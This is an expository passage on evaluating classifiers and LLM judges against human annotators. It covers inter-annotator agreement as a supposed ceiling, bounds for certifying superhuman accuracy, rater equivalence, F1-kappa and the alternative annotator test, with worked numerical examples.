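If two annotators are each right on 90% of the items, and they and the classifier make errors independently, the annotators agree with each other on 82% of the items. A classifier as accurate as they are also agrees with each of them on 82%. A more accurate classifier scores higher, up to 90% if it makes no errors. The programs that levelled off near the annotators' agreement on tweets may have become about as good as one annotator.

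In the running example, a second annotator with the same error rates as the reference labels would get an expected F1 of 0.75 against them. The classifier does worse, with an F1 of 0.67. The annotator would score well below a perfect classifier, which would get 0.87.

When annotators share errors, they can agree with each other more often than a perfect classifier agrees with either of them. If two annotators each mislabel 10 of 100 items, and 8 of those items are the same, they agree on 96% of the items. A perfect classifier agrees with each annotator on 90%.

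Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between annotators limits a model's measured performance. In the simplest simulation, each item has a single number, and two annotators say "yes" with a probability that rises smoothly with that number. Both annotators label 100 test items, and each labels half of 1,000 training items. A simple statistical model then learns from the training labels. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' average F1 against each other was 0.58, and the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67. The model did better because it always gives the more probable answer, which the annotators sometimes don't.

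Richie and colleagues then varied four things: how consistent the annotators were, how far apart they drew the line between yes and no, whether the model's answers were partly random, and whether the annotators used information that the model lacked. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Its lead usually grew when the annotators drew the line in different places, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. The model lost only when it lacked information, and most often when its answers were also partly random. The share of 46 out of 54 is a poor guide to real tasks, because Richie and colleagues chose the amounts of missing information so that both outcomes would occur. The results do suggest that a model will tend to fall short when people use information in the items that it lacks.

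Researchers who treat agreement between annotators as a ceiling on performance may abandon usable datasets. Richie and colleagues cite researchers who collected new human ratings of word similarity in 2015, partly because programs had already reached the annotators' level of agreement on older datasets. The older datasets may still have been useful for telling good programs from better ones.

The highest agreement a classifier can reach with a randomly chosen annotator depends on how people's answers to each item are spread. The classifier does best by giving each item's most popular answer, and it will then disagree with the annotator as often as people choose something else. Calculating this limit requires knowing how popular each answer is, and few datasets have enough annotators per item to estimate this. Suppose an item has two possible answers and 60% of people would choose the first.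 In samples of three people, the larger group makes up 76% of the sample on average, so the task looks more clear-cut than it is.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried several bias corrections on GoEmotions, a dataset with about 3.4 annotators per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimated rate of unavoidable errors ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the method. Across all the estimates, unavoidable errors made up between 38% and an impossible 103% of a representative classifier's errors. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks is that at least about a third of that classifier's errors are unavoidable. So nobody can tell from these labels whether the classifier is close to its limit.

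### Certifying that a classifier beats the average annotator

Agreement between annotators is evidence of how accurate they are, though it doesn't limit a classifier's score. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use this agreement to compare a classifier with the average annotator when nobody knows the true labels. They calculate an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier's lower bound is higher, the classifier is more accurate than the average annotator.

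The annotators' bound rests on the fact that two annotators agree whenever both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. Both are then right at least as often as the product of their accuracies, and averaging over all pairs gives

average annotator accuracy ≤ √(average pairwise agreement)

For annotators who agree on 82% of items, the bound is 90.6%, just above the true 90% in the example.

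Strictly, the average must also include each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. With three annotators, this raises the bound to 93.8%. Xu and colleagues leave out these self-comparisons when they calculate how confident they are in a result. This gives a lower figure, but the average accuracy of annotators of unequal skill can exceed it. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of the items. The formula without self-comparisons gives 77%, although their average accuracy is 80%.

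The classifier's lower bound is simply its agreement with the combined label, such as a majority vote:

agreement with the combined label ≤ classifier's accuracy

This requires a second assumption, that on items where the combined label is wrong, the classifier is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. With two classes, this means that the classifier repeats fewer than half of the label errors, so its measured accuracy is lower than its true accuracy.

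A classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes breaks this assumption, as the best model on RVL-CDIP probably does. In the example with the traps, the annotators' pairwise agreement of 90% gives an upper bound of 94.9% on their accuracy, or 96.6% with self-comparisons. The imitator agrees with the majority on every item, so it would be certified as more accurate than humans, although it is right on 85% of items and the annotators on 90%. The perfect classifier agrees with the majority on 85% of items and would not be certified. The assumption about the annotators holds in this example, so these errors come from the assumption about the classifier.

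Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on two tasks with known answers, and both held. Ten online workers named the most common colour in 100 pictures and the most common shape in another 100. They were right 84% of the time on colours and 54% on shapes. On pictures where the workers' combined answer was wrong, the weaker of two models was right 58% of the time on shapes, and both models were always right on colours. But these models had learned from computer-generated pictures, not from the workers' answers, so they could not have learned the workers' mistakes.

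They then applied the method to published results on real language tasks:

| Task | Test items | Upper bound for annotators, with self-comparisons | Upper bound for annotators, without | Best classifier's agreement with the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, five classes | 2,210 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Sentiment, two classes | 1,821 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10,000 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

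For the two-class sentiment task, Xu and colleagues could be only 62% confident, after allowing for chance, that the classifier beat the average annotator. For the sentence task, their figure is above 99% with the tighter bound, but the same formula gives about 70% with the guaranteed one. Both results also assume that the classifiers did not learn the annotators' errors, which is doubtful because the classifiers were trained on labels from the same datasets. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to test the assumptions where possible. Such a set would also allow a direct comparison, though its small size would make the answer rough.

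### Measuring classifiers in numbers of people

A certificate shows only whether a classifier beats the average annotator. Resnick and colleagues instead express a classifier's score as a number of people. They form benchmark panels of one, two, three or more raters, combine each panel's answers into one, and score both the panels and the classifier against one rater at a time. They call the plot of panel score against panel size a power curve. The classifier's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the classifier's score. In their illustration it is 1.96, so the classifier is slightly worse than a panel of two raters.

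Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on two-class items and make independent errors. Measured by agreement with one other rater, a single rater scores 82%, a majority of three scores 87.8% and a majority of five scores 89.3%. Two raters who break ties with a coin toss also score 82%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95% and independent errors scores 86%, which places it between panels of two and three raters. A perfect classifier scores 90%, more than a panel of any size.

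The result depends on how the evaluator combines the raters' answers, because a poor method makes the panels look worse and the classifier look better by comparison. Resnick and colleagues provide a method that predicts the next rater's answer from the answers so far, and prove that it is the best possible one for a common way of scoring probabilities.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, made a similar calculation for a panel of language models. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other in three datasets where many people had labelled each item. Li and colleagues found that 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels per item, respectively, would reproduce the spread of human opinion as closely as the 32 models did. They estimate that adding more models of the same kind would never raise these figures above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because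 the models tend to depart from human opinion in the same direction. When they measured how varied the models' departures were, instead of how large, the panel was equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. The equivalent number of people therefore means little unless the evaluator also says what the people and the models are supposed to reproduce.

### F1-kappa

Bulla and colleagues wanted a score for people that they could compare directly with a classifier's F1. Their F1-kappa takes each annotator in turn, treats the average of the other annotators' answers as the reference, and calculates an F1. It then corrects the average F1 for chance in the same way as kappa:

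F1-kappa = (F1 − expected F1) / (1 − expected F1)

To score a classifier, the evaluator replaces the answers of the annotator being scored with the classifier's answers and leaves the reference unchanged. Both are then scored against the same reference, which includes neither one's labels. The method also works when items can have several labels or when different people annotate different items.

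On moral values in Reddit posts, GPT-4's F1-kappa was 0.48 and the annotators' was 0.43:

| Moral value | GPT-4 | Human annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Loyalty | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Purity | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.19 |

GPT-4 was therefore closer to the other annotators' opinions than a typical annotator was. For a subjective question like this one, the developer may only want to predict what most people think.

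With two annotators and a yes-or-no question, F1-kappa reduces exactly to Cohen's kappa. In the running example, the F1 is 0.766 and the expected F1 is 0.115, so F1-kappa is 0.651/0.885 = 0.736, the same value as kappa. It therefore also depends on prevalence. Bulla and colleagues report that class imbalance did not affect F1-kappa in their simulations, but their simulated annotators replaced missed answers with random ones in proportion to how common each class was. If a classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, F1-kappa falls as positives become rarer, just as kappa does.

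### The alternative annotator test

F1-kappa gives two numbers to compare but no rule for deciding whether a classifier can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose such a rule for language models, based on at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators the model matches and how many the left-out person matches.
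2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, which reflects the higher cost of human labels.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

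Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Given enough items, a model can pass with a margin of 0.2 even if an expert does better on 30% of the items and the model does better on only 12%. Passing therefore means that the model is good enough for its price, but it may be somewhat worse than the expert.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six language models passed the test with some form of prompt. Whether a model passed depended little on its accuracy. In a task about how two words are related, GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38% of the items but passed, because pairs of annotators agreed on only 33%. In a comparison of chatbot conversations, it matched the experts' majority on 68% and failed, although the experts agreed with each other on only 66%. The second dataset had only about 82 items per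 expert, so GPT-4o may have failed by chance.

A model can do well on the test by imitating the annotators as well as by being accurate. Calderon and colleagues compare models by the probability that a model does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. They prove that a model which always predicts the majority answer gets the highest possible value. In the example with the traps, the perfect classifier and the imitator both get this maximum, which is 1.

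### How developers check automated graders

Companies that build language models often use one model to grade another's answers and check the grader against experts. In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a benchmark of conversations about health, GPT-4.1 judges whether each answer meets criteria that physicians wrote. OpenAI compared these verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same answers and calculated a macro-F1 of 0.71. OpenAI also scored individual physicians, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician on five of the benchmark's seven themes.

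Comparison with physicians makes the macro-F1 of 0.71 meaningful. Suppose half of the criteria are met, and each physician judges 80% of all criteria correctly, with independent errors. Two physicians would get a macro-F1 of 0.68 against each other, and a perfect grader would get 0.80 against either physician.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest recent comparison, using a successor to the alternative annotator test. The earlier test requires the same annotators to label every item, which is rare in large projects. AltRA-Test draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's answer, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10%, with an allowance for chance. For example, if alpha is 0.70 with human labels alone, it can fall to about 0.67 with the model's answers included.

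Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Using the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised the share to 47%, but this probably overstates the models' performance, because several attempts give more chances to pass by luck. Counted this way, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, and the two GPT-5.6 models passed on 8 and 9 of 17. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the humans' alpha was 0.90 and no mixed panel exceeded 0.61.

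One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, contains small photographs and also has separate reference labels. The average annotator labeled 94% of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test on an easy task where people rarely make mistakes. It is weaker evidence for tasks where most people make the same mistake, because the test would pass a model that imitates them.

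Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by the humans and the model limits every test based on human labels. In their simulation of such a bias, though, worse models still passed less than 5% of the time. They also found that a model giving random answers can pass when the humans' alpha is below 0.1, because the margin grows with the humans' disagreement. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

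Low agreement among experts also makes it easier for a model to look better than people. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examined ratings of the quality of classroom teaching, on which even expert raters are very unreliable. By standard measures, a family of small models trained for the task reached "super-human" results. Methods that allow for unreliable labels showed that the models relied on misleading cues, and that both models and humans had racial biases. Hardy estimated that adding GPT models' ratings to human ratings would make the overall ratings worse. On some tasks, though, the small models could cut human costs by 80% and reduce bias.

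With labels like these, a classifier can get a "super-human" score and still make many errors. Suppose two raters each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent errors. They agree with each other on 58% of the questions. A model that answers 75% correctly, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with either rater on 60%. That is above the human level, but the model still gets a quarter of the questions wrong.

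Evaluators can also bias the reference labels by showing experts the model's answers. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of a language-model judge for teaching videos, had 12 experts score 12 videos on ten dimensions, first without seeing the judge's scores and then with them. A researcher set the reference scores after reviewing the experts' ratings, their discussion and the judge's comments, so the judge could influence the scores used to evaluate it. The study therefore also compared the judge with an average of the experts' blind scores, calculated after dropping the highest and lowest of the 12. In the second round, the researchers replaced some of the judge's scores with deliberate errors to see whether the experts would notice.
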